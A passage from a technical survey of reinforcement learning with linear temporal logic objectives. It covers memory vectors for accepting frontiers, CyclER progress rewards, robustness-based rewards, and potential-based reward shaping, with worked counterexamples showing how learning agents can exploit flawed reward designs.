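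The visit-based discounting in the 2023 version corrects this example, but failing runs can still earn rewards before they fail. Suppose the corridor has a shortcut that cuts the trip to room B from five steps to one in each direction. Each time the robot takes the shortcut towards B, it has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down permanently before it arrives. A robot that alternates between the rooms and always takes the shortcut is certain to break down eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Until then, it keeps visiting both rooms and earns a reward for every visit.

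| Policy | Discounting by time, γ = 0.99 | Visit-based score, η = 0.99 | Visit-based score, η = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alternate by the long route | 17.1 | 1 | 1 |
| alternate by the shortcut | 40.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The visit-based scores are returns multiplied by 1 − η. The robot takes the shortcut with time-based discounting and the long route with visit-based discounting. But if the long route succeeded only half the time and otherwise failed before the first visit, the robot would take the shortcut at η = 0.99 and the long route at η = 0.999.

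## Why the agent must be able to see the frontier

The comparison of returns in the corridor assumed that the robot can alternate between rooms A and B, but a positional policy on the product cannot do this. Whenever the robot returns to the corridor, the automaton is in x₀, whichever room it just left. The product state is therefore the same each time, so the policy must either always choose A or always choose B.

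The frontier is {F₂} after a rewarded visit to A and {F₁} after a rewarded visit to B, but only the program that gives out the rewards keeps track of it. The agent earns 1 for entering room A on some trips and 0 on others, and it can't tell from the product state which it will get. In a finite Markov decision process, some positional policy is guaranteed to have the highest discounted return only if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. When the frontier is hidden, the reward also depends on the history.

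### The counterexample

Oura and colleagues built an experiment around this problem. Their robot moves among nine locations, numbered 0 to 8. Location 4 is a corridor and the others are rooms. The robot starts in room 7. It must enter rooms 0 and 8 from the corridor infinitely often, in any order, and never enter rooms 2, 3, 5 or 6. If a stands for entering room 0, b for entering room 8 and c for entering a forbidden room, the task is the patrol formula GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c. Its automaton stays in x₀ unless the robot enters a forbidden room.

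In the corridor, the robot picks one of the eight rooms and reaches it with probability 0.9. The step back from room 0 or room 8 also succeeds with probability 0.9. A failed move leaves the robot where it is. Once in the corridor, a robot that alternates between rooms 0 and 8 is therefore certain to satisfy the formula. But both accepting transitions start from the product state (corridor, x₀), and they require different actions. A positional policy can choose only one of these actions in that state, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

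The experiment used Q-learning with a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95. There were 100 learning sessions, with 1,000 episodes and 10,000 iterations. Oura and colleagues compared three methods:

| Method | What the state shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| their own, with a memory of visited sets | which sets the robot has visited in this round | satisfies the formula, learns faster |
| conversion to a single accepting set | which set comes next in a fixed order | satisfies the formula, learns more slowly |
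| accepting frontier outside the state | neither | fails |

The same failure occurred when the automaton marked states as accepting instead of transitions. Such an automaton can have separate states for "just read a" and "just read b", but the step back into the corridor has the empty label, which can take the automaton to the same state in both cases.

The failure can be hard to notice during training. If the robot keeps entering room 0, its rewards stop, and Q-learning gradually lowers the estimate for that choice. Once the estimate falls below the one for room 8, the robot switches rooms and earns a reward again. The changing estimates act as a crude memory, so the robot can keep visiting both rooms as long as it is learning. When the designer ends training and fixes the policy, the robot stops switching.

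### Would a coin toss be enough?

The counterexample rules out only policies that always take the same action in the same state. A policy that tosses a fair coin before each trip satisfies the formula with probability 1, as in the two-room corridor.

The reward even favours the coin toss over a fixed choice. These are the discounted returns for a robot that starts in the corridor, with Oura and colleagues' settings and the frontier rule from the previous section:

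| Policy | Discounted return | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| always room 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| fair coin | 10.3 | 1 |
| alternate | 18.5 | 1 |

Q-learning would not normally find this policy, because its final policy takes the action with the highest estimate. It would choose between two actions at random only if their estimates were exactly equal and the software broke ties at random. Exploration during training is too rare to substitute for this. In the experiment, the probability of a random action was 0.95 divided by the number of visits to the current state, which gives only about 14 random actions in the first million visits to a state.

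Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, so they could move towards the coin toss. However, with discrete actions they usually compute these probabilities with a softmax, which never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. Four of the eight actions in the corridor lead to forbidden rooms. If the robot enters one of them on 1 trip in 1,000, it has a 0.37 chance of surviving 1,000 trips and is certain to fail eventually. Its satisfaction probability is therefore 0, although its return is almost as high as the fair coin's. The designer would have to remove the unlikely actions after training.

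A random patrol is also slow. With ten rooms next to the corridor, it needs about 29 trips on average to visit them all, instead of ten.

### A memory vector

Oura and colleagues' remedy is to add the missing record to the automaton's state. The record is a memory vector v with one entry for each accepting set. An entry is 1 if the run has visited that set in the current round and 0 if it has not, so all entries start at 0. After each automaton transition e, three functions update the vector:

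1. The visit function produces a new vector, with a 1 for every accepting set that contains e and a 0 for every other set.
2. The maximum function compares this vector with v, entry by entry, and keeps the larger number. Entries that were already 1 therefore stay 1.
3. The reset function changes the result to all 0s if every entry is 1. Otherwise, it leaves the result as it is.

In symbols, v′ = reset(max(v, visit(e))).

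The states of the augmented automaton are pairs (x, v). Each old accepting set Fⱼ has a new version that contains a transition only if the old transition was in Fⱼ and entry j of v was 0 beforehand. The agent earns a reward for any transition in at least one new set.

In the patrol task, x₀ becomes three states. As long as the robot avoids the forbidden rooms, they work as follows:

| Memory vector | After a only | After b only | After a and b together |
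|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0), reward | (0, 1), reward | (0, 0), reward |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), no reward | (0, 0), reward | (0, 0), reward |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), reward | (0, 1), no reward | (0, 0), reward |

The empty label changes nothing. The vector (1, 1) never appears, because the reset happens within the same step. The memory no longer matters after a visit to a forbidden room, so all copies of x₁ can merge into one state. The augmented automaton therefore has four states.

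The corridor now has a separate product state for each of the three vectors. A positional policy can choose room 8 when the vector is (1, 0) and room 0 otherwise. The robot then enters rooms 0, 8, 0, 8 and so on, and earns a reward each time.

Adding the vector does not change the task. Oura and colleagues prove that the augmented automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the original. The vector never blocks a transition, so every run of one automaton corresponds to a run of the other. If the original run visits every accepting set infinitely often, it completes infinitely many rounds, each with a first visit to every set. These first visits belong to the new accepting sets, so the augmented automaton accepts too. Conversely, every transition in a new accepting set comes from one in the corresponding old set, so the original accepts whenever the augmented automaton does.

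### All accepting sets or none

Oura and colleagues show in their first lemma that, under a positional policy, each recurrent class of the new product contains transitions from either every new accepting set or none of them.

To see why, suppose that a recurrent class contains a transition from the first new set but none from the second. The run takes every transition in a recurrent class infinitely often, so it earns infinitely many rewards for the first set. Each of these rewards requires entry 1 to be 0, but the visit changes that entry to 1. Only a reset can change it back, so resets happen infinitely often. After each reset entry 2 is 0, and the next reset happens only when every entry is 1, so between two resets the run must visit the second set while entry 2 is 0. That visit is a transition from the second new set, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for any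 two sets.

By the lemma, the robot cannot keep earning rewards forever while neglecting a room. If it always chooses room 0, the vector becomes (1, 0) on the first visit and never changes. The run has then settled in a recurrent class where the transition into room 0 is still in the old set F₁ but no longer in the new one, so the robot earns no more rewards.

This argument works only because the vector is part of the state. In the original product, entering room 0 from (corridor, x₀) only sometimes earns a reward, so the transitions in a recurrent class do not determine which rewards the robot earns there.

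### What the theorem guarantees

Oura and colleagues say that a policy positively satisfies a formula if it satisfies the formula with probability greater than 0. Their main theorem assumes that some positional policy on the product with the augmented automaton positively satisfies the formula. Under the reward just described, there is then a discount factor γ* below 1 such that any algorithm that maximises the expected discounted return with γ > γ* will find such a policy.

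The proof uses the lemma to compare policies whose satisfaction probability is 0 with policies whose satisfaction probability is positive. The first kind can earn rewards only before the run settles in a recurrent class, and in a finite process the expected total of these rewards has a bound that doesn't depend on γ. The second kind has some chance of settling where the rewards never stop, so its return grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and eventually exceeds the return of the first kind.

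However, the theorem does not promise the highest satisfaction probability. Suppose the robot can choose between two buildings. The first is the familiar one with the distant room B. In the second, both rooms are one step away, but the entrance works only half the time and otherwise locks the robot out for good. The robot alternates between the rooms in either building. If getting to both buildings takes equally long, the returns at γ = 0.99, counted from arrival with a reward of 1 per new set, are:

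| Building | Discounted return | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| distant room B | 17.1 | 1 |
| unreliable entrance | 25.1 | 0.5 |

The agent chooses the unreliable entrance, which agrees with the theorem because 0.5 is greater than 0. Neither the memory vector nor a higher γ removes the advantage of fast loops. Oura and colleagues leave maximising the satisfaction probability to future work.

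### The cost in states

With n accepting sets, the memory vector can take 2ⁿ − 1 values, since it is never all 1s. The counter construction needs only n copies of the automaton. Oura and colleagues therefore estimate that their automaton has about (2ⁿ − 1)/n times as many states:

| Accepting sets | Memory vectors | Copies with a counter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 6.2 |
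| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 102 |

They argue that their method should still need less experience because a much larger share of its transitions earns a reward. Their experiment supports this for two accepting sets, where the automaton is only about 50% larger. It gives no evidence about ten sets, where tabular Q-learning would have to learn separate estimates for up to 1,023 versions of every location.

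The number of vectors that occur in practice may be much smaller. For example, if the building forces the robot through ten rooms in a fixed order, only ten vectors appear. A designer with many accepting sets and no such restriction might reasonably prefer the counter. The counter also allows a positional policy to succeed, since the current copy shows which set comes next.

A neural network avoids the problem of table size because it can read the memory as n extra inputs, one for each accepting set. What it learns about moving around with one memory vector can also help with others, but it may not learn to use these inputs correctly.

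### The tracking frontier

*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for robots with continuous states and actions. Its "embedded product" has states (s, q, T), where s is the environment's state, q is the automaton's state and T is a tracking frontier, the collection of accepting sets that the run still has to visit. The program tracks only the current triple and never builds the whole product.

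T starts with all the accepting sets. When the automaton enters a state that belongs to Fⱼ, the program updates T as follows:

- if T contains Fⱼ, it removes Fⱼ;
- if T is empty, it refills T with every set except Fⱼ;
- otherwise, it leaves T unchanged.

The agent earns a reward only if T contains Fⱼ on arrival, before this update.

The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, produces a single action for each state, so it cannot choose between actions at random. Cai and colleagues train a separate pair of networks for each automaton state, which divides a task into simpler parts. This would not help in the patrol task, because the automaton stays in x₀ and the same networks must handle the trips to both rooms. They can determine which room is next only from T.

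The published update rule has a flaw, which appears when a robot alternates between rooms A and B:

| Room entered | T on arrival | Reward | T afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | F₁, F₂ | yes | F₂ |
| B | F₂ | yes | empty |
| A | empty | no | F₂ |
| B | F₂ | yes | empty |

The last two rows repeat forever, so the robot earns a reward for room A only once, although it is doing the task perfectly. This run is a counterexample to Cai and colleagues' version of the all-or-none lemma, because it meets the embedded accepting set for F₂ infinitely often but the one for F₁ only once. Their proof does not account for the visit that refills T, which earns no reward and leaves its own set out of the next round. With a single accepting set, the rewards end after the first visit, as they do under the older definitions of the accepting frontier. Refilling T with all the sets as soon as it becomes empty,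 as the memory vector does, fixes both faults.

Even so, the published rule still stops the rewards of a robot that always chooses A.

Cai and colleagues combine their frontier with the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues to maximize the satisfaction probability. The factors are set to 0.99 at rewarded visits and 0.9999 elsewhere. With these settings, a rewarded visit by the alternating robot in the two-room corridor has a value of about 0.90 under the published rule and 0.95 if T refills at once. The true satisfaction probability is 1, so the flaw has little effect here.

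One of the paper's supporting theorems is too strong, however. It equates the limit of the return, as the discount factors approach 1, with the probability of ever reaching one of the accepting sets. Suppose a robot visits A and B once each and then enters room C. It reaches both sets with probability 1, but its return tends to 0 because it earns only two rewards and each shrinks to 0. The limit should be the probability of settling in a recurrent class where the rewards never stop. The proofs also assume that the states divide into a transient class and finitely many recurrent classes. This is always true of a finite Markov chain but not of a continuous one, which is the paper's main setting.

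### Does the 2023 version answer the counterexample?

Hasanbeig and Abate co-wrote the paper on the tracking frontier, but the 2023 version of their method does not use that paper's solution. Hasanbeig and colleagues still define the product as pairs (s, q), and the agent's estimates depend only on these pairs. They rely on the claim that the automaton's state determines the frontier, which is false for the automaton in the counterexample.

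Their optimality theorem is consistent with the counterexample only trivially, because it defines the highest satisfaction probability as the best that a policy can achieve if it always takes the same action in the same state. In Oura and colleagues' building, that maximum is 0 on the product without a memory vector. A robot that enters only room 0 would therefore count as optimal, even though it could satisfy the task with probability 1 by remembering which room it entered last.

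The proof treats an accepting end component as an accepting recurrent class, which hides this difficulty. The corridor, room 0 and room 8 form an accepting end component, but no positional policy on this product visits both rooms infinitely often.

The 2023 method can still work if the automaton's own states show which set comes next. The states of the three-state automaton in the grid experiment, which tests for one area at a time, do show this. With the smaller two-state automaton, the designer has to add the frontier to the state.

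## Paying for progress between accepting visits

Even when an agent can see the frontier, it gets no reward until it reaches an accepting set, which may take a long time. Suppose a robot has to visit a red, a green and a yellow region repeatedly, and its automaton has one accepting state, which it reaches only after visiting all three. If the robot moves at random and has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each step within an episode, it needs about 1,000 episodes to get its first reward.

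Progress rewards shorten the wait for a reward. If the robot is also rewarded for reaching the red region, it receives a reward in about 1 episode in 10. But it can then collect rewards without ever finishing a round.

### A loop that never accepts

In the automaton from Shah and colleagues' earlier example, the transition from 1 to 2 belongs to both the accepting loop 3 → 1 → 2 → 3 and the loop 1 → 2 → 0 → 1, which never reaches the accepting state 3.

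Suppose the robot earns 1/3 every time it takes a transition of the accepting loop, so that a full lap earns 1. A lap through 1, 2 and 0 then earns 1/3. If every transition takes one step, the accepting loop has the higher average reward per step, 1/3 against 1/9. But if the robot has to cross the building to get from state 2 to state 3, and this takes 20 steps, the average for the accepting loop drops to 1/22, and the robot earns more than twice as much by never finishing that loop. The other loop has the higher average whenever the crossing takes more than seven steps.

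Visit-based discounting makes this exploit worse because the loop through 1, 2 and 0 has no accepting visits, so every lap earns an undiscounted reward of 1/3. At γ = 0.99, a robot on the accepting loop earns at most 100 in total. A robot on the other loop earns 100 in 300 laps, and its total keeps growing after that.

### Cycle Experience Replay

Shah and colleagues' remedy is Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER). Like the accepting frontier, it records what has already earned a reward in the current round, but it tracks automaton transitions instead of accepting sets.

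Before training, a depth-first search lists the minimal accepting paths, which lead from the starting state to an accepting state, and the minimal accepting cycles, which lead from one accepting state to the next, possibly the same one. "Minimal" means the route contains no smaller loop.

During training, the program works as follows:

1. It records every automaton transition the agent takes. The policy receives this record as an input, along with the states of the environment and the automaton.
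2. When the agent reaches an accepting state or the episode ends, the program looks back over the steps since the last accepting visit.
3. For each route c on the list, it adds up 1/|c| for every transition of c that the agent took, where |c| is the number of transitions in c. Each transition counts at most once. The program uses the paths before the first accepting visit and the cycles after it.
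4. It chooses the route with the highest total and gives the agent that route's rewards, each at the step where the agent took the transition.
5. After an accepting visit, it clears the record.

These rewards replace the reward of 1 per accepting visit in eventual discounting. A robot that circles through states 1, 2 and 0 now earns 1/3 the first time it moves from 1 to 2 and nothing on later laps.

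### Four steps in FlatWorld

Shah and colleagues work through an example in FlatWorld, a plane with coloured regions. The agent has to visit red, green and yellow infinitely often and never enter blue. The automaton starts in state 1, and its accepting state is 0.

In four time steps, the automaton passes through the states 1, 2, 2 and 3. The agent reaches red, then moves without reaching a new region, then reaches green. There are three minimal paths to the accepting state:

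| Path | Reward for red | Reward for green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three colours at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, then yellow and green at once | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

CyclER chooses the last path, so the agent earns 1/3 for red and 1/3 for green. The agent would have earned nothing if only accepting visits were rewarded.

### Why every completed round is worth 1

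A round earns at most 1, because a route has |c| transitions and each earns 1/|c| at most once. A completed round earns exactly 1, because the automaton states since the last accepting visit contain a minimal route, which we get by cutting out every detour that returned to an earlier state. That route is on the list, and the agent has taken all of its transitions.

A long round is therefore worth the same as a short one, and the analysis is almost the same as for eventual discounting. A satisfying run again earns 1/(1 − γ). A failing run with n accepting visits earns 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ for its completed rounds and less than γⁿ for the unfinished one. If no failing run makes more than M accepting visits, the return V(π) satisfies

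0 ≤ (1 − γ) · V(π) − P(π) ≤ 1 − γᴹ⁺¹.

The unfinished round adds little to the error. For a path with 20 accepting visits before a dead end and γ = 0.99, the error is 0.182 without progress rewards and at most 0.190 with them.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the error is at most ε if γ is at least (1 − ε)^(1/(M+1)). Since the score is never lower than a policy's satisfaction probability, the policy with the highest score has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best policy's. For ε = 0.1, the condition requires γ to be at least 0.995 if M is 20 and about 0.9999 if M is 1,000.

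The guarantee depends on M, a limit on the number of accepting visits in failing runs. Shah and colleagues describe M as a limit on every failing run, but their formula limits only the average. In the loop where a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down after each visit, the average is 1,000 visits, but no limit holds for every run because the robot can make any number of visits before it fails. A limit on the average is enough for the guarantee. The quantity 1 − γⁿ⁺¹ rises ever more slowly as n grows, so its mean is never greater than its value at the mean of n.

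As with the bound for eventual discounting, even the average may have no limit if policies can be random. Shah and colleagues' experiments use random policies with continuous actions, so the assumption may not hold there.

### Credit in hindsight

The reward for a step depends on later steps. If the episode ended when the agent reached red, the best path would be "red, then yellow and green at once", and the agent would earn 1/2 for red. If it goes on to green, it earns only 1/3 for red. The program therefore has to wait until the round ends to supply the rewards, which is awkward for Q-learning and other methods that update an estimate after each step.

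This does not change how whole runs rank under visit-based discounting. The discount is constant within a round, so only the round's total reward affects the return. That total is the largest share of any listed route that the agent has completed. A designer could therefore reward each increase in that share immediately and get the same return. In the example, the agent would receive 1/2 for red, 1/6 for green and 1/3 for yellow.

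The guidance can also reward the agent for starting a route it cannot finish. In FlatWorld, yellow and green do not overlap, so the path that sets the reward for red at 1/2 is impossible to complete. Shah and colleagues have the agent learn its route from experience because some routes are infeasible, but an infeasible route can still score highest early in a round. Suppose a two-step route has an impossible second step, while a feasible route has ten steps, none shared with the first route. The agent earns 1/2 for one step on the impossible route and needs six steps on the feasible one to earn more. A perfect learner would still choose the feasible route, but a learner that explores only a few steps ahead could get stuck on the impossible one.

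### Unfinished rounds in short episodes

An unfinished round earns little reward compared with an endless series of completed rounds. Suppose one route always takes the agent through two of a round's three transitions and then stops at a wall. Another has a 0.6 chance of allowing endless rounds and otherwise fails at once. At γ = 0.99, the first route scores 0.0067 and the second scores 0.6, after multiplying by 1 − γ.

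But in an episode long enough for only one round, the totals are 0.67 and 0.6, so the agent would prefer the wall. With two rounds per episode, the second route averages about 1.19, and the agent would prefer it. Training episodes in FlatWorld lasted 120 steps, and the trained agents averaged only 2.0 accepting visits in longer test episodes. Training with 120-step episodes could therefore produce the wrong ranking in a task with such a choice.

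### How many cycles there are

The search has to list every minimal route in advance, and the program has to score each one. Shah and colleagues' automata were small:

| Domain | States | Transitions | Minimal accepting cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| Zones | 8 | 35 | 44 |
| Buttons | 3 | 9 | 4 |

They noticed no significant slowdown but warn that it could matter for complex formulas. In the worst case, the number of minimal cycles grows extremely fast as states are added. If an automaton has one accepting state and five others, with a transition between every pair of states, it has 325 minimal cycles that pass through the accepting state and at least one other. With ten others, it has 9,864,100.

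At the other extreme, an automaton may have too few transitions for CyclER to help. The automaton for GF a needs only one state, and its accepting cycle is a single transition, so CyclER doesn't change the reward. Shah and colleagues make the same point about FG a.

### Experiments with a competing task reward

Shah and colleagues' agents maximised an ordinary task reward plus λ times the reward for the formula. In FlatWorld, the task reward came from purple bonus regions. In Zones, a simulated robot had to keep visiting four coloured zones and lost a little reward in hazard areas. In Buttons, it had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles, and it could collect bonuses elsewhere.

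The main baseline was Voloshin and colleagues' method, which gives a reward only at accepting visits and relabels past experience with other automaton states to learn faster. Shah and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested the best policies in extended episodes. The table shows the average number of accepting visits:

| Reward for the formula | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
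|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER, plus task reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| accepting visits only, plus task reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| accepting visits only, no task reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| two robustness-based rewards, plus task reward | not tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Agents rewarded only at accepting visits largely ignored the formula and collected bonuses. In FlatWorld, they averaged a task reward of 103.4, compared with 45.3 for CyclER. One agent settled in a corner where several purple regions lay close together.

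Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always prioritizes the formula over the task reward, provided there is a gap between the formula scores of the best policies and all others. If the task reward ranges from 0 to 1 per step, its discount factor is 0.98 and the gap is 0.5, λ has to exceed 100. Designers rarely know the gap, so Shah and colleagues chose λ by trial. With CyclER in FlatWorld, λ = 100 produced no accepting visits, 300 produced 2.0 on average and 400 produced 2.1. The task reward fell from 62.7 to 37.2 and then 34.3.

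An accepting visit does not prove that an agent has learned the task. One agent trained in FlatWorld without the task reward visited all three colours once, then turned back and made no clear progress towards another round. A test that checked only whether the agent reached the accepting state would have counted this as a success. Even CyclER's averages of about two visits are weak evidence about behaviour that must continue forever, and the experiments do not estimate satisfaction probabilities.

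CyclER's advantage is smaller without a competing task reward. On a simpler FlatWorld task with two regions to visit and one to avoid, the baseline learned to succeed consistently, but CyclER learned faster and reached a higher reward. The experiments show that progress rewards help, but none removed the record of past transitions, so they don't show how often agents would collect these rewards repeatedly without it.

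### Rewards based on robustness

The two baselines in the last row of the table use quantitative semantics, which replace "true" and "false" with a number called robustness. In these experiments, the robustness of "the robot is at button 1" is minus the distance to the button. The rules for combining formulas are simple:

- "not" changes the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger;
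- G takes the smallest value over time, and F the largest.

This gives a sensible score for a task such as "reach red and never enter blue", but it fails badly for recurrence tasks on finite episodes. The value of F a at a given step measures how close the robot gets to a, at its closest, from then on. This value can only fall as the episode runs out, so G F a equals the value of F a at the last step, and nothing the robot did before that step affects the score.

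Suppose two buttons are 10 metres apart and the robot has to keep pressing both. Its score is minus the distance to the farther button at the end of the episode. A robot that waits halfway between the buttons scores −5, the best possible score, without ever pressing either. A robot that walks back and forth and presses both ends the episode at a random point on the line between them, so it averages −7.5.

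This probably explains why agents trained on these rewards improved their scores without making any accepting visits. One baseline used the robustness of the whole episode. The other used the robustness of a window that can be shorter, but Shah and colleagues set it to the full length of a training episode in Zones and Buttons.

The approach suits tasks that end. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build monitors that produce a steady stream of such rewards from a version of temporal logic for finite runs. Their monitors match true-or-false ones on a quantitative measure of task completion and outperform them in some environments. However, a formula over finite runs cannot express that something recurs forever.

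### Paying for getting closer

A variant of CyclER uses robustness differently, rewarding the agent for getting closer to one automaton transition at a time. Shah and colleagues used this variant in Zones and Buttons, so only the FlatWorld results test the plain rewards of 1/|c|.

Their description of the variant is inconsistent. The formula uses the signed change in robustness, divided by |c| and by the full range of robustness values, so it penalizes moving away as much as it rewards moving closer. In the appendix, the agent instead receives a reward if the change is positive. The formula also applies only on steps where the automaton takes a transition of the chosen route, but in the worked example the agent receives a reward for approaching the green region while the automaton stays in the same state.

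These differences determine whether an agent can exploit the reward. Suppose the greatest possible distance is 10 metres and the route has three transitions, so each metre of approach adds 1/30 to the reward. If only improvements count, a robot can keep collecting reward by stepping one metre forward and one metre back. In a 700-step episode it makes 350 approaches and receives about 11.7, more than it would for completing eleven rounds. With signed changes, each step back cancels the reward for the step forward.

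In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar cancellation for agents that gather evidence from images to complete a set of subgoals. Their reward is the change in the share of verified subgoals, minus a penalty for errors, so an agent that loses a subgoal's verification and regains it makes no net progress. Rewarding the current share at every step would reward the same subgoal repeatedly. In their tests, rewarding changes raised the rate of fully correct completion by 3.2 percentage points over rewarding the current share. These tasks all end after a limited number of steps.

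Signed changes do not always cancel in CyclER, because the target changes with the automaton state. In the earlier example, the automaton has the accepting loop 3 → 1 → 2 → 3 and another loop through 1, 2 and 0. In state 2, the robot approaches the place that would take it to state 3, going from 10 metres away to 1 metre, and earns 0.3. It then triggers the transition to state 0 instead. On the way back through states 0 and 1, it moves away from that place without a penalty, because state 0 isn't on the accepting loop and the transition from 1 to 2 is already in the record. Back in state 2, it can approach the same place again and earn another 0.3. Four laps earn 1.2, which is more than the robot earns for a completed round of the accepting loop.

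| Version of the reward | Stepping back and forth | Circling through 1, 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| formula as written | nothing | at most one reward per transition |
| signed change at every step | cancels out | 0.3 per lap |
| improvements only | 1/30 every two steps | at least 0.3 per lap |

The proof for CyclER does not rule out farming the progress reward, since it relies on rewards of exactly 1/|c| that the agent can earn only once. Shah and colleagues' training curves show no sign of farming. The progress reward rose first, and accepting visits followed soon after. But a different layout of places and transitions could make farming possible.

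### Training on sequences

Another way to avoid farming is to use the automaton's cycles as instructions and give no reward for partial progress. Jackermeier and Abate do this in DeepLTL, which trains one policy for many formulas. They search for accepting cycles much as CyclER does, then turn each cycle into a sequence of steps. Each step lists the labels that advance the automaton along the cycle and the labels the agent should avoid because they lead elsewhere.

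In training, the agent receives a random sequence. It earns 1 for completing the whole sequence and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid, and either event ends the episode. Completing only part of a sequence earns nothing, so the agent cannot collect partial rewards repeatedly. Because rewards are delayed, training begins with single-step sequences and moves on to longer ones once the agent does well.

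Given a new formula, DeepLTL builds the automaton, lists the sequences that lead to acceptance from the automaton's current state, and follows the one with the highest estimated value. On six recurrence tasks, it averaged more accepting visits than GCRL-LTL, the only earlier multi-task method known to handle such tasks. DeepLTL averaged 17.8 visits and GCRL-LTL 6.7 on one task in a grid of letters, but the gap was only 1.7 to 1.3 on the hardest task for a simulated robot.

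An accepting cycle is endless, so DeepLTL cuts its sequence off after k accepting visits. A route that allows k visits and then leads to a dead end therefore gets as high an estimated value as one whose visits continue forever. Discounting by time still favours fast, risky loops. Jackermeier and Abate outline, but do not test, a variant with eventual discounting in which each step is marked to show whether it leads to an accepting state.

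*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) continues this line of work with a policy that reads sequences of logical formulas taken from the automaton. An attention mechanism helps the policy take later subgoals into account.

### Relabelling, prediction and adaptive rewards

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) keeps a sparse reward at accepting states but gives the agent goal locations that would advance the automaton. When the agent misses its goal, the method relabels the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal, so the agent can learn to navigate from failed attempts. A separate estimate predicts whether an action will lead to a safety violation, and the agent chooses only among actions predicted to be safe.

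Without relabelling, the average success rate on tasks other than the endless one fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. On the endless task, which required the agent to visit two goals in turn and avoid an obstacle, the full method succeeded in 62.5% to 82.5% of test episodes, depending on the robot. Two earlier methods, one of which used shaped rewards, never succeeded. But an episode counted as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps, so an agent that completed one loop and then turned back would also have succeeded.

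Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, use neither an automaton nor progress rewards. One network reads the history and predicts whether the agent will complete the task later, and the policy uses that network's internal features as a substitute for the automaton's state. On a recurrence task with a simulated four-legged robot, they report these average rewards over five seeds, where the agent earns 1 for each completion:

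| Method | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.0905 | 0.0027 |
| CyclER | 0.0724 | 0.0216 |
| accepting visits only | 0.0566 | 0.0328 |

Actor-Predictor learned the slowest, which fits its lack of progress rewards, but it ended with the highest average. The gap between CyclER and the unshaped reward is small compared with the variation between seeds. This experiment had no competing task reward, so the result agrees with Shah and colleagues' simpler FlatWorld comparison.

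Brozovich and colleagues also tested a counting task in which the agent must complete one errand n times and then another n times. No finite automaton can represent this task for every n. Even with n limited to 15, CyclER needed an automaton with 137 states, and it reached only n = 2. Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 with four of five seeds. Actor-Predictor's theoretical guarantee covers tasks that end when the automaton reaches an accepting state, so it does not extend to GF a.

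Some designers adjust the progress reward during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 method that checks the agent's success rate after each block of episodes and changes the rewards for automaton progress if the rate is too low. This may help an agent that is stuck, but success has to be defined as completing repeated rounds. Otherwise, the method could leave the rewards unchanged for an agent that stops after one round.

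*RECREG* (2026) applies a cycle-based reward inspired by CyclER to safety tasks and compares it with a potential that rises as the automaton nears acceptance. In experiments on a grid with coloured cells and bombs, the cycle-based reward made learning more stable and led to the best policy. The potential made learning less stable, and with one algorithm the agent learned a safe policy that earned no reward. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* nevertheless adds a potential to its frontier reward, because the frontier reward alone gives the agent no guidance on the way to an accepting set.

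## Potentials over automaton states, and when they stop cancelling

CyclER needs a record of rewarded transitions to stop an agent from collecting progress rewards repeatedly. Potential-based shaping needs no such record, because the agent gains a reward for getting closer to an accepting state and loses it when it moves away.

The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, with higher numbers for more promising states. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

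F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) uses an earlier experiment to explain why the exact form of the extra reward matters. In 1998, two researchers gave an agent an intuitive extra reward while it learned to ride a bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the potential-based reward F does not change which policy is optimal.

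### Why a loop earns nothing

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a finite process the potentials are bounded, so the first term shrinks to 0 as n grows. The potentials therefore add −Φ(s₀) to the return of every run from s₀, whether or not it loops forever, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

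When the objective is average reward, the designer leaves out γ. The extra rewards over n steps then add up to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so any loop back to the same state adds 0, and the average extra reward per step shrinks to 0 as n grows.

### Distance to an accepting state

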